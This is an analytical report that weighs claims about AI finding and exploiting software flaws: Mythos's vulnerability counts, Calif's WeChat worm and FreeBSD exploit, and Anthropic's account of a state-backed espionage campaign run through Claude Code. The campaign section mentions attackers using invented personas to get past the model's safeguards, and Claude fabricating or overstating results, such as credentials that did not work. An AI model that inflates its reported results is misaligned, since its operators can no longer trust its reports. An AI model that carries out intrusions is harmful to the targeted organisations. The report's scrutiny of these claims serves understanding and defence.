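In a larger review in May, people checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. The Decoder reports that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. The April review measured exact agreement, which is a stricter test for such findings because a flaw downgraded from critical to high fails it. The April figure was still much higher, so the 198 reports were probably not typical of the findings that mattered most. They may have been better reports, or included many minor flaws that were easy to rate.

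The remaining counts come from Help Net Security and from *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО* on the Russian technology site OpenNET. They cover open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Maintainers are the people who look after such a project.

| Anthropic's counts in late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
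| High or critical candidates that people checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| Those that stayed high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reports to maintainers, any severity | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes | 97 |
| Public advisories | 88 |

The number of fixes mostly reflects how quickly busy maintainers can work, so 97 fixes from 23,019 candidates doesn't show that nearly all of the candidates were false. *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*, on the Czech site Root.cz, explains that Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and that much of that time had not yet passed.

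A better reason for doubt is that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidates. Echo, a software security company that compiled the figures, warns that the reviewed ones were probably not chosen at random. But there is some evidence against this doubt. OpenNET says that 1,129 of the reports to maintainers went out without prior review. Maintainers must have accepted at least 984 of these, or 87%, even if they accepted all 467 of the reviewed reports. This assumes that maintainers agreed the flaws were real, as OpenNET says. Help Net Security uses the word "acknowledged", which could mean only that maintainers had received the reports.

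If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202 severe-rated findings, about 3,900 would still be rated high or critical. Anthropic's claim of thousands may therefore be true, but 198 reviews were not enough to establish it.

Mythos's most severe ratings were the least reliable. Of the 27 flaws whose public advisories had CVE identifiers, Mythos had rated eight critical. Only one was still critical after outside scoring and the maintainers' own assessments. For a flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates other software, Mythos described an attacker taking control of other users' work. Temporal's maintainers gave it a severity score of 2.3 because the attacker would already need a powerful internal credential. A model that reads only source code can easily miss that requirement, because source code doesn't show how people set up and protect the software in practice.

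Maintainers have good reason to be wary of AI-written reports. In comments that Willison collected, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, recalls months of "AI slop", security reports that were obviously wrong or low-quality, but says the reports then became good quite suddenly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes a similar change and says many of the reports he now gets are really good.

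Stenberg was much less impressed by Mythos. Root.cz reports that Mythos found one low-severity security flaw in curl, and that he called the excitement about the model mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found problems at a markedly higher rate than earlier tools. His verdict is valuable because he knows the code and can tell a real flaw from one that only looks plausible. But he had already been receiving large numbers of AI-assisted reports, so earlier tools may have left little for Mythos to find, and a low count in a heavily examined project is weak evidence about less examined ones.

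Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different result. According to OpenNET, it used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers know their own code, and they have little reason to inflate the number because they have to fix what they find. But they had early access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme, so they aren't fully independent. The tenfold increase also doesn't show how much better Mythos is than Opus 4.6, because the browser version changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

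Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one batch in October and credited AI-driven searching for the volume. Attackers were already using one of them. By then, the U.S. government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack had gained only 26 Microsoft entries in 2026. Some of the other flaws in the October batch may be just as usable, but the fixes show only that those flaws existed, not that anyone had a working exploit for them.

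## Separating what people did from what the AI did

Public accounts of WeWorm give the AI very different amounts of credit. The headline of OODA Loop's brief on the New York Times story, *A.I. Models Built a Computer Worm That Could Rapidly Hack WeChat Accounts*, mentions no people. Việt Anh (2026), in *Mã độc AI chấn động thế giới*, tells Vietnamese readers that the AI did not build the attack from start to finish, and that Duong took part in the project as well as directing it. Even Calif's article is inconsistent. In the text, Calif writes that "our team found the bug" while working with AI, but in the timeline it writes "Our AI discovered the bug".

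These accounts could all describe the same events, because the AI may have done nearly all the work at one stage and almost none at another. A claim about the AI's role is easier to judge one stage at a time.

### Eight stages of work

| Stage | What human work looks like | Record that would show it | What is public about WeWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Picking an app, and a part of it, worth attacking | Planning notes and the first instructions to the AI | Calif says people chose |
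| Preparing the harness | Writing instructions, connecting tools, setting up test copies | Instruction files with dates and authors | Calif wrote "skills" to steer the AI |
| Finding the flaw | Reading code, or telling the AI where to look | Full session logs, including searches that found nothing | The AI found it using the skills |
| Judging it exploitable | Separating dangerous flaws from harmless bugs and false alarms | The AI's list of candidates, and who accepted or rejected each | Nothing |
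| Writing the exploit | Writing code, or correcting the AI's approach | Prompts and a history of changes to the code | Team and AI worked together; no split given |
| Debugging on devices | Restarting phones, interpreting crashes, suggesting what to try next | Device logs matched to session logs | Nothing |
| Making it spread | Deciding how a captured account reaches the next one, and fixing failures | Prompts, code history and records of failed runs | No details beyond the "babysit" remark |
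| Testing safely | Isolating phones and accounts, deciding when to stop | A test plan and a record of approvals | Calif says people decided how |

The "skills" are the most informative entry. A skill here is a set of written instructions that an AI model loads for a particular kind of job. The Next Web reports that Calif told The Hacker News it had written skills to guide an AI through the attack surfaces of messaging apps, the parts an outsider can reach. The AI then used them to find the WeChat flaw. The skills might contain general advice that any security student could write, or they might use years of experience to direct the AI almost straight to the call-handling code. Calif hasn't published them, so readers can't tell how much of the search its experts had already done.

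Duong's remark that the team had to "babysit the entire process" is similarly hard to interpret. MDZ's *Crean con inteligencia artificial un "artefacto" capaz de vulnerar cuentas de WeChat* reports it as continuous human supervision throughout development. But babysitting could mean restarting a session whenever it froze, or noticing that the AI had misunderstood a crash and redirecting it. The two might take the same number of hours, but the first requires little more than patience, while the second may require an expert.

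There is no public information about whether an engineer or the AI judged the flaw exploitable. Calif says its AI discovered the bug "sometime in July" and its engineers became aware of it on 23 July, which suggests that the AI was searching without an engineer following every result. Calif reported the bug to Tencent the next day, six days before it had a working exploit, so an engineer or the AI had quickly decided that the bug was serious. The AI deserves much of the credit for that decision if it put the bug at the top of a short list, but the credit belongs to an engineer if they picked it out of several hundred candidates.

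### Three percentages from one project

Some announcements try to show how much of the work the AI did by giving a percentage. Suppose a team keeps a complete log while building an exploit. In the invented figures below, an action is one command or message, and a decision is a choice that changed what happened next.

| Stage | Actions: AI / people | Hours: AI / people | Decisions: AI / people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
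| Choosing the target | 0 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Preparing the harness | 50 / 25 | 1 / 6 | 0 / 2 |
| Finding the flaw | 1,150 / 10 | 14 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Writing the exploit | 550 / 20 | 9 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Debugging and testing | 150 / 40 | 6 / 8 | 0 / 3 |
| **Total** | **1,900 / 100** | **30 / 20** | **2 / 8** |
| **AI's share** | **95%** | **60%** | **20%** |

The team's claim that AI did 95% of the work and a skeptic's claim that it did 20% could both be true, based on the same log.

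Measuring the AI's share by actions also makes a wasteful model look better. If a better model had needed 400 commands instead of 1,900, with the same 100 human actions, the AI's share would have fallen from 95% to 80%. Measuring by hours has a different problem, because a team can run many copies of a model at once. Ten copies working through the same 30 hours would log 300 hours of AI work, which would raise the AI's share from 60% to 94% even if people worked just as long.

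Decisions are closer to what most people mean by being in charge, but they are hard to count and vary enormously in importance. Choosing WeChat and naming a folder are both decisions. A percentage is useful only if the announcement says what the team counted, and even then a reader should look for the stages the count leaves out.

### Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%

The best-known percentage for an AI's share of the work comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic says the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" independently.

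It then puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". This range and the earlier one seem to add up to 100%, but the earlier one covers only tactical work, which excludes strategy, such as deciding whom to spy on. If people did all the strategic work, both ranges can be right only if tactical work made up at least 89% of the total. That may be true, but Anthropic doesn't define either term or say what unit it measured effort in.

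Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, so the figure is probably closest to the actions column of the invented log. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, too many for a person to read and approve each one. That is good evidence that much of the work ran without supervision. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which work at inhuman speed without any AI.

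Anthropic's data is also incomplete because it covers only what passes through Claude. People had built a framework that split attacks into small tasks, tracked progress and passed the work to Claude. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists some of the human work: operators divided up the tasks, wrote the prompts and invented personas to get around the model's safeguards. Weeks of engineering outside Claude would leave little trace in Anthropic's records. In the invented log, leaving out target choice and harness preparation raises the AI's share of the hours from 60% to 71%.

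Anthropic's account of the human role is more useful than the percentage. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised using stolen login credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

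The AI accounts for between 86% and 99% of the time in each example, depending on which ends of the ranges apply, but a person gave every approval. AI News reports four to six critical human decision points per campaign, a count that Anthropic's full report doesn't contain.

The ten-minute reviews are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check all claimed results carefully. SC Media said this raised a question about how autonomous the operation was. Some checks are quick, such as trying a stolen password, but finding out which of fifty "critical discoveries" are real could easily take an operator longer than the AI took to produce them. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the checking took, or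 whether its figure for the human share includes it.

Press coverage made the claim stronger. Ars Technica's headline, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), keeps only the top of the range and applies it to the whole attack, even though the article reports researchers' doubts about the figure.

Most critics complained about missing evidence. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who also criticized the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, said Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". Indicators of compromise are traces, such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value".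 BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information.

The complaint is fair, but indicators of compromise would mainly have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks happened. An address or a file fingerprint can't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. To check the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need the session records, or at least a count of human messages, the time between them, and the rule Anthropic used to classify work as human or AI. Anthropic could have published those counts without naming a victim.

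Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. This makes the 2025 account more plausible, since the same pattern has apparently recurred, but the report comes from the same company with the same view of the data. The GTG-1002 evidence is good enough to believe that Claude did a large amount of the hands-on work, but the exact percentage is best treated as Anthropic's impression.

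### What 44 prompts reveal

Calif released a much better record of an earlier project. In March 2026, the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system that many servers run, published an advisory for CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that let an attacker run commands in the kernel, the core of the system. Three days later, Calif asked Claude to write an exploit. Ryan A. (2026) says in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* that "Claude wrote everything itself" and lists the 44 prompts that Calif typed, with the spelling mistakes left in.

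The prompts support the literal claim that Claude wrote the code, since none of them contains code and several are only "i want a shell" or an instruction to continue. Claude's output also included information its operators didn't have. Ryan A. admits that the team hadn't heard the name of one common debugging technique until they read it in Claude's write-up.

But the prompts also show what people contributed:

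- The first prompt gave Claude a link to the public advisory, so Claude didn't have to find the flaw.
- When Claude began working outside a real vulnerable system, the operator objected and told it to install one.
- The operator pointed Claude to an earlier exploit in another folder as an example to learn from.
- The operator rejected approaches that needed access a remote attacker wouldn't have, and questioned a change to the default settings.
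- The operator defined success as full control from outside the machine, and later asked for another test.

Without those corrections, Claude might have produced something that ran perfectly but wasn't a remote attack on a normal FreeBSD system. A person who couldn't tell the difference might have announced it as one. The corrections took only a few minutes to type, so counting actions or hours would give them almost no weight.

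Some prompts required much less expertise. From the 31st onwards, most are about writing the explanation, packaging the code and retesting. AI may even have written the example exploit. Calif later published several FreeBSD exploits that AI had written in the same month, and the folder name in the prompt resembles the name of one of them.

The list has its own weaknesses as evidence. It leaves out Claude's replies, so readers can't see how many dead ends came between one prompt and the next. The final prompt asks Claude to repeat all the session's prompts, which suggests that the list is Claude's reconstruction, not an export from the logging system. Two entries are identical, down to a typo. The operator may have pasted a message twice, or Claude may have copied one into the wrong place.

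The write-up's subtitle calls this the first remote kernel exploit, to Calif's knowledge, "both discovered and exploited by an AI". The version on Calif's blog quotes the advisory, which credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The subtitle therefore combines work by two organisations, and the published prompts cover only the exploit. A commenter in the FreeBSD forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* likewise noted that Calif's project was only writing an exploit for a flaw already made public.

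Calif has since used more modest language. Its *An AI audit of FreeBSD* calls the March result the first "AI-assisted" exploit of its kind. It adds that FreeBSD's maintainers, who wrote the software, helped narrow the later audit by telling Calif what to focus on. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), which introduced the series, describes the aim as exploring what is possible "when your pair top models with human expertise". That is a sensible way to find bugs, but it makes the project a poor test of what either the models or the experts can do alone.

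Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) says its write-ups include the exact prompts so that readers can see "how much of it was steering and how much was the model". Calif has published prompts more than once, but has released none for WeWorm. Those prompts would probably reveal the flaw, which Calif is still keeping secret. Calif could disclose the number of prompts and the hours of supervision without revealing it.

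### Taking one contributor away

Even a perfect log can't record what would have happened without the AI or the experts. The operator who corrected Claude might have found the answer alone by evening, or Claude might have corrected its own mistake ten minutes later. Finding out requires repeating the work without the AI, or without the experts.

Having the same team repeat the work without the AI measures how much the AI helped them. Running the same model without the experts measures what the experts added. Switching to a weaker model in the same harness, with the same people, tools and instructions, measures what the stronger model added. If the weaker model does almost as well, most of the credit probably belongs to the harness or the people who wrote it.

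The team should use new targets of similar difficulty for these tests, because researchers who have already found a flaw will remember it and seem more skilled the second time.

The shares of credit given to the people and the AI needn't add up to 100%. Suppose a team finishes an exploit in nine days with AI, but neither the team nor the model can finish alone within a month. Without either one, there would be no exploit within the month, so each could be given full credit. There is therefore often no good answer to what share of the work the AI did, but there usually is one to what would change without it.

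### Small models and a narrowed search

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited CVE-2026-4747 fully autonomously. This is the same FreeBSD flaw that Calif's operator had given to Claude in an advisory. Shortly afterwards, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested much smaller models on a much easier version of the problem.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models only the function that contained the flaw, with an explanation of where its data came from, and asking them to assess it. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder. Only one of the eight fully explained it, a second came close, and another labeled the code secure.

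Fort concludes that a company's advantage lies in "the system, not the model". He argues that a good harness will narrow the search to the right piece of code, after which a cheap model is often enough. AISLE runs such a system, so this conclusion suits its business, but it published the full transcripts, which is more than most vendors do.

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then repeated the test on seven models and added the results. The models were right in all 20 runs on the flawed code but in only 6 of 19 on the repaired code, where only one model was right all three times.

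These results change what the original eight out of eight means. Three of the models reported a vulnerability in every run, whether or not the code had one. Their answers on the flawed code described the real weakness, so they weren't just guessing. But someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have used their verdicts to tell the flawed function from the repaired one.

False alarms matter even more across a whole program. If ten of a program's 100,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to find the ten real flaws among them. The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is unknown, and the repaired FreeBSD function was probably unusually likely to trigger a false alarm, but the rate would have to be very low for the model's reports to be usable without another filter.

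Critics objected that Fort had removed the hardest part. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the difference to finding a needle in a haystack versus telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received hints about what to look for as well as where. Fort had acknowledged both points in his article and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replied that a well-designed harness would supply such context anyway.

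That reply is only partly convincing. Software can do the narrowing, but the test doesn't show that small models can do it, or that a harness can do it without a strong model inside. When challenged in the comments on the essay, Fort distinguished his "toy experiments" from AISLE's complete system, which has found flaws in heavily examined software. By AISLE's count, it and Anthropic each found three FreeBSD flaws with CVE identifiers in one release cycle, after the flaws in Anthropic's showcase had been patched. This is reasonably good evidence that AISLE's system works. But Fort says the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its success can't show that small models would be enough.

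A second replication came closer to a proper comparison because it used a coding agent, which can open files, run commands and follow up on what it finds. Fort's models couldn't do this. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security combined an open-source agent with two models already on the market, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder treats both efforts as evidence against the idea that only Mythos can do this work, though neither Fort nor Vidoc disputes that Mythos is very capable.

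In WeWorm's case, the skills may have narrowed the search. Calif could find out by giving a weaker model the same skills and the same version of WeChat, and then giving its original models the app without the skills. If the weaker model also found the flaw, more of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the skills. The best time to run these tests is before Calif presents the technical details at a conference, because models trained after that may learn about the flaw from their training data.

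## Checking the time figure

Calif gives figures of two days and one week for WeWorm, which add up to nine days, but the dated timeline at the end of its article covers at least 19. The Next Web credits Swati Khandelwal of The Hacker News with spotting the gap. Both totals could be accurate, because there are several ways to measure how long a job took.

### Four clocks

Elapsed time is calendar time from start to finish, including nights, weekends and waiting. Human working time is the part of that time when at least one person was working on the job. Person-hours are the total hours worked by everyone, so two people working together for one hour count as two person-hours. Model running time is the total hours run by all copies of the AI model, with each copy's hours counted separately.

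The four can differ widely for the same job. Suppose two engineers start at 9:00 on Monday and spend four hours preparing. Five copies of a model then spend 20 hours each searching for flaws. At 9:00 on Tuesday, one engineer picks the best result and turns it into a working exploit by 15:00.

| Clock | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Elapsed time | Monday 9:00 to Tuesday 15:00 | 30 hours |
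| Human working time | 4 + 6 | 10 hours |
| Person-hours | (2 × 4) + 6 | 14 hours |
| Model running time | 5 × 20 | 100 hours |

The team could truthfully announce any of these, and "built in ten hours" would make the best headline.

The most useful time figure depends on what the reader wants to know. Elapsed time matters most to a software maker trying to release a fix before somebody attacks. Person-hours are a better guide to how many such projects a small team could take on. Model running time helps to estimate the AI bill. A team can often cut elapsed time by running more copies of a model at once, but that doesn't reduce total running time and may increase it.

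Some short announcements make it fairly clear which kind of time was measured. Calif's list of its write-ups describes an attack on a version of the mail server qmail as "One prompt, 101 minutes, and a working exploit". Since there was only one prompt, most of the 101 minutes was presumably model running time. But "about two days" for a team working with AI could be any of the four kinds.

### Where the count starts and ends

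A firm can start counting time when it begins preparing, when the AI begins searching, when the AI finds a flaw, or when an engineer reads about the flaw. It can stop at the first crash, the first successful takeover, a version that works reliably on several devices, or a demo that is ready to film. The choice of start and end points can change the reported time more than the use of AI did.

*Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW built an attack on Chrome from three separate flaws in six days. That would be extremely fast if the team found all three flaws and combined them in that time, but less surprising if it already knew about the flaws when the six days began.

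Time figures usually leave out three kinds of preparation. One is building the harness. Calif hasn't said how long it took to write the skills that guided its AI. Some of that time should count toward WeWorm, since somebody starting from nothing would have to write something similar, but not all of it, because the skills were for messaging apps in general and Calif is studying several.

Time spent on earlier research is harder to measure. Calif's list has 30 write-ups dated from 3 March to 22 July 2026, many of them about finding or exploiting flaws with AI, so by late July its engineers had had months of practice at this kind of work. It's normal to leave that practice out of the time figure, but the figure then describes how fast an experienced team can do another job of this kind, and is a poor estimate of how long a newcomer would need.

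The third is time spent on failed targets. If a team spends four days on each of five apps and finds a usable flaw only in the last, it can truthfully say that the successful project took four days. But a client who hired the team to break into one of the five apps, no matter which, would have waited twenty days.

### The WeWorm timeline

Calif dates the AI's discovery of the bug only to "sometime in July", and its engineers learned of it on 23 July. WeChat banned Calif's accounts from 25 to 28 July. Calif completed the Android exploit on 30 July, the iOS exploit on 2 August and what it calls the "polished worm demo" on 11 August.

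| From | To | Elapsed days |
|---|---|---:|
| Engineers learn of the bug, 23 July | Android exploit, 30 July | 7 |
| Engineers learn of the bug, 23 July | iOS exploit, 2 August | 10 |
| Engineers learn of the bug, 23 July | Polished demo, 11 August | 19 |
| Android exploit, 30 July | Polished demo, 11 August | 12 |
| iOS exploit, 2 August | Polished demo, 11 August | 9 |
| Earliest possible discovery, 1 July | Android exploit, 30 July | 29 |
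| Earliest possible discovery, 1 July | Polished demo, 11 August | 41 |

If the AI began its search on 1 July, the project took 41 days. It could have taken longer, because "sometime in July" is when the search succeeded, and the search could have started in June. But if the AI found the bug on the morning of 23 July after an hour's work, 19 days is about right.

The bug may have waited up to three weeks for an engineer to look at it. That wait counts towards elapsed time but not person-hours, because it involved no labour. An attacker would also be delayed if the AI produced reports faster than anyone could read them.

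These differences greatly affect the claimed speed-up. Calif says such a worm used to take a larger team "months". If that meant 90 days, finishing in nine days would be a tenfold speed-up, 19 days nearly fivefold, and 41 days about twofold.

Readers of the news coverage probably took the figure to mean elapsed time. World Journal's *加州Calif AI電腦蠕蟲 能快速駭入微信 騰訊回應了*, which summarises the New York Times story, says the researchers built the worm in just over a week. Someone apparently added the two days to the week and treated the total as continuous time.

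### Can the two accounts both be right?

Calif hasn't explained the difference between the figures, so any explanation is inference. The two most obvious are that Calif left out the days when its accounts were banned, or that it counted only working time.

Leaving out the four days of the ban shortens the gap between learning of the bug and finishing the Android exploit from seven days to three, which is close to the first figure of "about two". The engineers may well have been stuck, since it is hard to test an attack on WeChat calls without a WeChat account. But they could have kept studying the code, and Calif doesn't say that the ban stopped its work.

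The ban ended before Calif had finished the first exploit, so it can't explain the second figure. The demo was ready 12 days after the Android exploit, and Calif says the worm took a week. Subtracting the ban from the whole project leaves 15 days, still well over nine days.

Working time is a better explanation. There were 14 weekdays from 23 July to 11 August, counting both dates, or 12 if the team lost two to the ban. Two days plus a five-day working week makes seven, which is only a little over half of those 12. Calif also had other work in that period. It published four other write-ups, on 27 July and on 5, 6 and 10 August, and had a conference talk scheduled for 5 August. This supports the explanation only weakly, because Calif doesn't name the people who built WeWorm, and they may have had nothing to do with the other projects. Counting only weekdays may also be too generous to Calif,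 because it completed the iOS exploit on Sunday 2 August.

The two days are hard to account for even as working time. Calif says they included finding the bug, but the AI had found it before the engineers knew about it. The two days would therefore have to combine some of the AI's search with the engineers' later work, possibly weeks apart. The dates fit better with eSecurity Planet's version, in which the AI found the bug earlier and the two days cover only the exploit. Calif got its accounts back on 29 July and finished the Android exploit on 30 July, which is two days if you count both dates.

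It is also unclear whether "one more week" includes work on the iOS exploit. If the week began after that exploit, nine days remained before the demo, seven of them weekdays. That fits Calif's figure, but then neither figure covers the three days between the Android and iOS exploits. If the week began after the Android exploit, it was spread over 12 days, which would require more time off. Calif may instead have had the worm working several days before 11 August and spent the remaining time polishing the demo.

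Calif was probably counting working time, perhaps roughly and from memory. If so, the nine-day figure is honest but would mislead most readers, who would expect a worm begun on the first of the month to be ready by the tenth. Until Calif explains its figures, the safest statement is that its engineers had a polished demo 19 days after they learned of the bug, and that Calif says the work took about nine days.

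### Five days for the M5 exploit

Calif made a similar claim in May 2026 about the M5, the chip in Apple's latest MacBooks. The M5 has a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which uses hardware to block memory corruption attacks. Calif built an exploit that got past MIE and gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

The primary source is Calif's blog post, which Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quoted on 14 May. Calif wrote that Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tooling, and they had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif described this as "in a week", while TechRadar and others reported five days. Calif also used the five-day figure in July, when *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reported that it took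 "about five days to go from bug discovery to a polished exploit".

The dates allow for all of these figures. From 25 April to 1 May is six days, or seven if you count both dates. The five days may be the working week from Monday 27 April to Friday 1 May, but this is a guess and would leave out the weekend when Dang found the bugs. The disagreement is much smaller than for WeWorm, and readers can see it because Calif gave an exact date for the discovery.

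Five days of elapsed time is a poor measure of labour. If Dang and Maine worked every day from 25 April to 1 May and Blazakis worked every day from 27 April, they put in 19 person-days between them. Calif hasn't published their hours, so they may have worked far less. A message below the May post congratulates the team on succeeding within a "120-hour window", which is just five days multiplied by 24. Nobody works 120 hours in five days, although a model could run that long.

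The five-day count also leaves out the search, because it starts when Dang found the bugs. Calif calls the discovery accidental, so it may be impossible to say how much search time to include. The team had already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that work despite this kind of memory protection, and it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July. Five days is therefore a good estimate of how long a team already working on Apple's defences, and using Claude Mythos Preview, took to turn these two bugs into an exploit. It doesn't show how long a team would need to break into a MacBook starting without any known bugs.

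TechRadar compared the five days with the years Apple invested in the protection. Apple spent those years designing a defence and building it into its chips, whereas Calif needed to find only one way past it. These are different jobs, so the ratio of the two times doesn't show how much AI sped up either one.

Blazakis and colleagues also invited other researchers to build an exploit from the same two bugs, on a modern macOS device with all of MIE switched on, and to document how they did it. Everyone who accepted would have the same starting point and the same goal, so their times would be easier to compare with each other than the times in most announcements, provided they recorded their hours.

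### Four hours for the macOS exploits

The shortest figure comes from August. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* reports that an AI agent, working for Calif, produced exploits for two flaws in four hours. In the primary source, *Password Fiction* (2026), Stefan Esser of Calif writes that "we" built the exploits, and that everyone in the story except one outside researcher was running a model. He doesn't mention an agent or say which steps the AI did. The Next Web may have learned more from another source, but Calif's post on its own doesn't support a headline that gives the AI all the credit.

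Calif also started with much more of the work already done than it had with WeWorm. On 6 August Apple released an emergency update that fixed one flaw in Screen Sharing, a feature that lets somebody control a Mac from another computer. The update came with a notice naming the feature, so Calif's engineers already knew that a serious flaw existed and roughly where it was. They compared the software before and after the update to find out what Apple had changed. Other people had discovered the flaw, and Esser's four-hour figure doesn't include their time.

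They then repeated the process for an older flaw that Apple had fixed on 27 July. Another researcher had published a full explanation of that flaw before Calif started, although Esser doesn't say whether Calif used it. Neither flaw involved memory corruption, and Esser says the attacks work on the first try every time. WeWorm's flaw was in memory handling, which is often harder to exploit reliably, so the two projects would be hard to compare even if Calif had timed them in the same way.

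Esser also seems to measure time in two ways. In his timeline, Calif starts work on 8 August and has "a working exploit about four hours later", which sounds like elapsed time for one exploit. Further down, he gives the result as two exploits in four hours, "on and off, across a busy weekend", which sounds like working time for both. If the first exploit alone took four hours of continuous work, there was no time left for the second. The most natural reading is that four hours is a rough total of working time, but Calif hasn't published a log.

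For a Mac owner, the more useful measure is the time from Apple's fix to a working attack. Calif's engineers were in the Asia-Pacific region, where it was Saturday 8 August, but in California it was Friday, the day after the update. A skilled team therefore had an exploit within a few days of the fix at most, whichever time zone Esser meant. The Next Web reports that by 12 August the Dutch national cyber security centre had learned of attackers using the flaw to install software that mines cryptocurrency.

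Putting the three claims side by side shows how little the headline figures have in common.

| | WeWorm | M5 exploit | Screen Sharing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calif's figure | About two days plus one week | "In a week", later "about five days" | Four hours |
| Starting point | The search, by Calif's account | Two bugs already found | Apple's fixes |
| End point | A worm on three phones | An exploit for one kind of computer | Two exploits for one feature |
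| Elapsed time | 19 days from engineers' awareness; possibly 41 or more | 6 days | Four hours or a weekend |
| Human working time | Possibly nine days | Not published | Possibly four hours |
| Person-hours | Not published | Not published; three people named | Not published |
| Model running time | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Calif's reported times fell by a factor of about thirty between May and August, then rose again for WeWorm. Most of the difference probably comes from what Calif had to do and when it started counting, rather than from changes in the AI's speed.

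### The minimum record

A vendor that wants outsiders to take its time figure seriously should publish at least:

- the date and time, with the time zone, when the search began, when the AI found the flaw, when a person first looked at it, and when each exploit first worked;
- what counted as finished, and how much of the time went on polishing the demo;
- how many people worked on the project, and roughly how many hours each of them spent;
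- which models ran, how many copies, and for how long;
- any interruptions, and whether the figure leaves them out;
- which tools, instructions and earlier findings the team reused, and roughly how long those took to make;
- which other targets the team tried in the same effort, including those where it found nothing.

A team can keep most of this record fairly easily if it starts on the first day. Reconstructing it later is much less reliable, because people tend to remember the productive days and forget the waiting. The record can be short. For the invented two-day project, it could read: "Two engineers spent 14 person-hours over 30 hours of elapsed time, from the start of preparation to the first working exploit. Five copies of one model ran for 20 hours each, without interruption. We reused no earlier tools and tried no other targets."

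## Testing the comparison with human work

A speed-up is the time a job takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. For WeWorm, the time with AI could be 9, 19 or 41 days, depending on what counts as time and when the count starts. Those figures are imprecise, but they come from the people who did the work, and two of them are based on dates. The only estimate of the time without AI is that the work would take "a larger team months", and Calif has published no measurement to support it.

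Calif hints at whom it has in mind when it writes that such capabilities have long existed in the hands of "well-funded, sophisticated actors", presumably intelligence services and the companies that supply them. Somebody with Duong's experience may have a good idea of how long those groups take, but he would be thinking of other projects against other software. Calif also hasn't stated a number that outsiders could check.

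### A fair comparison

To measure the speed-up properly, a team as skilled as Calif's would have to attack the same version of WeChat without AI and stop at the same point.

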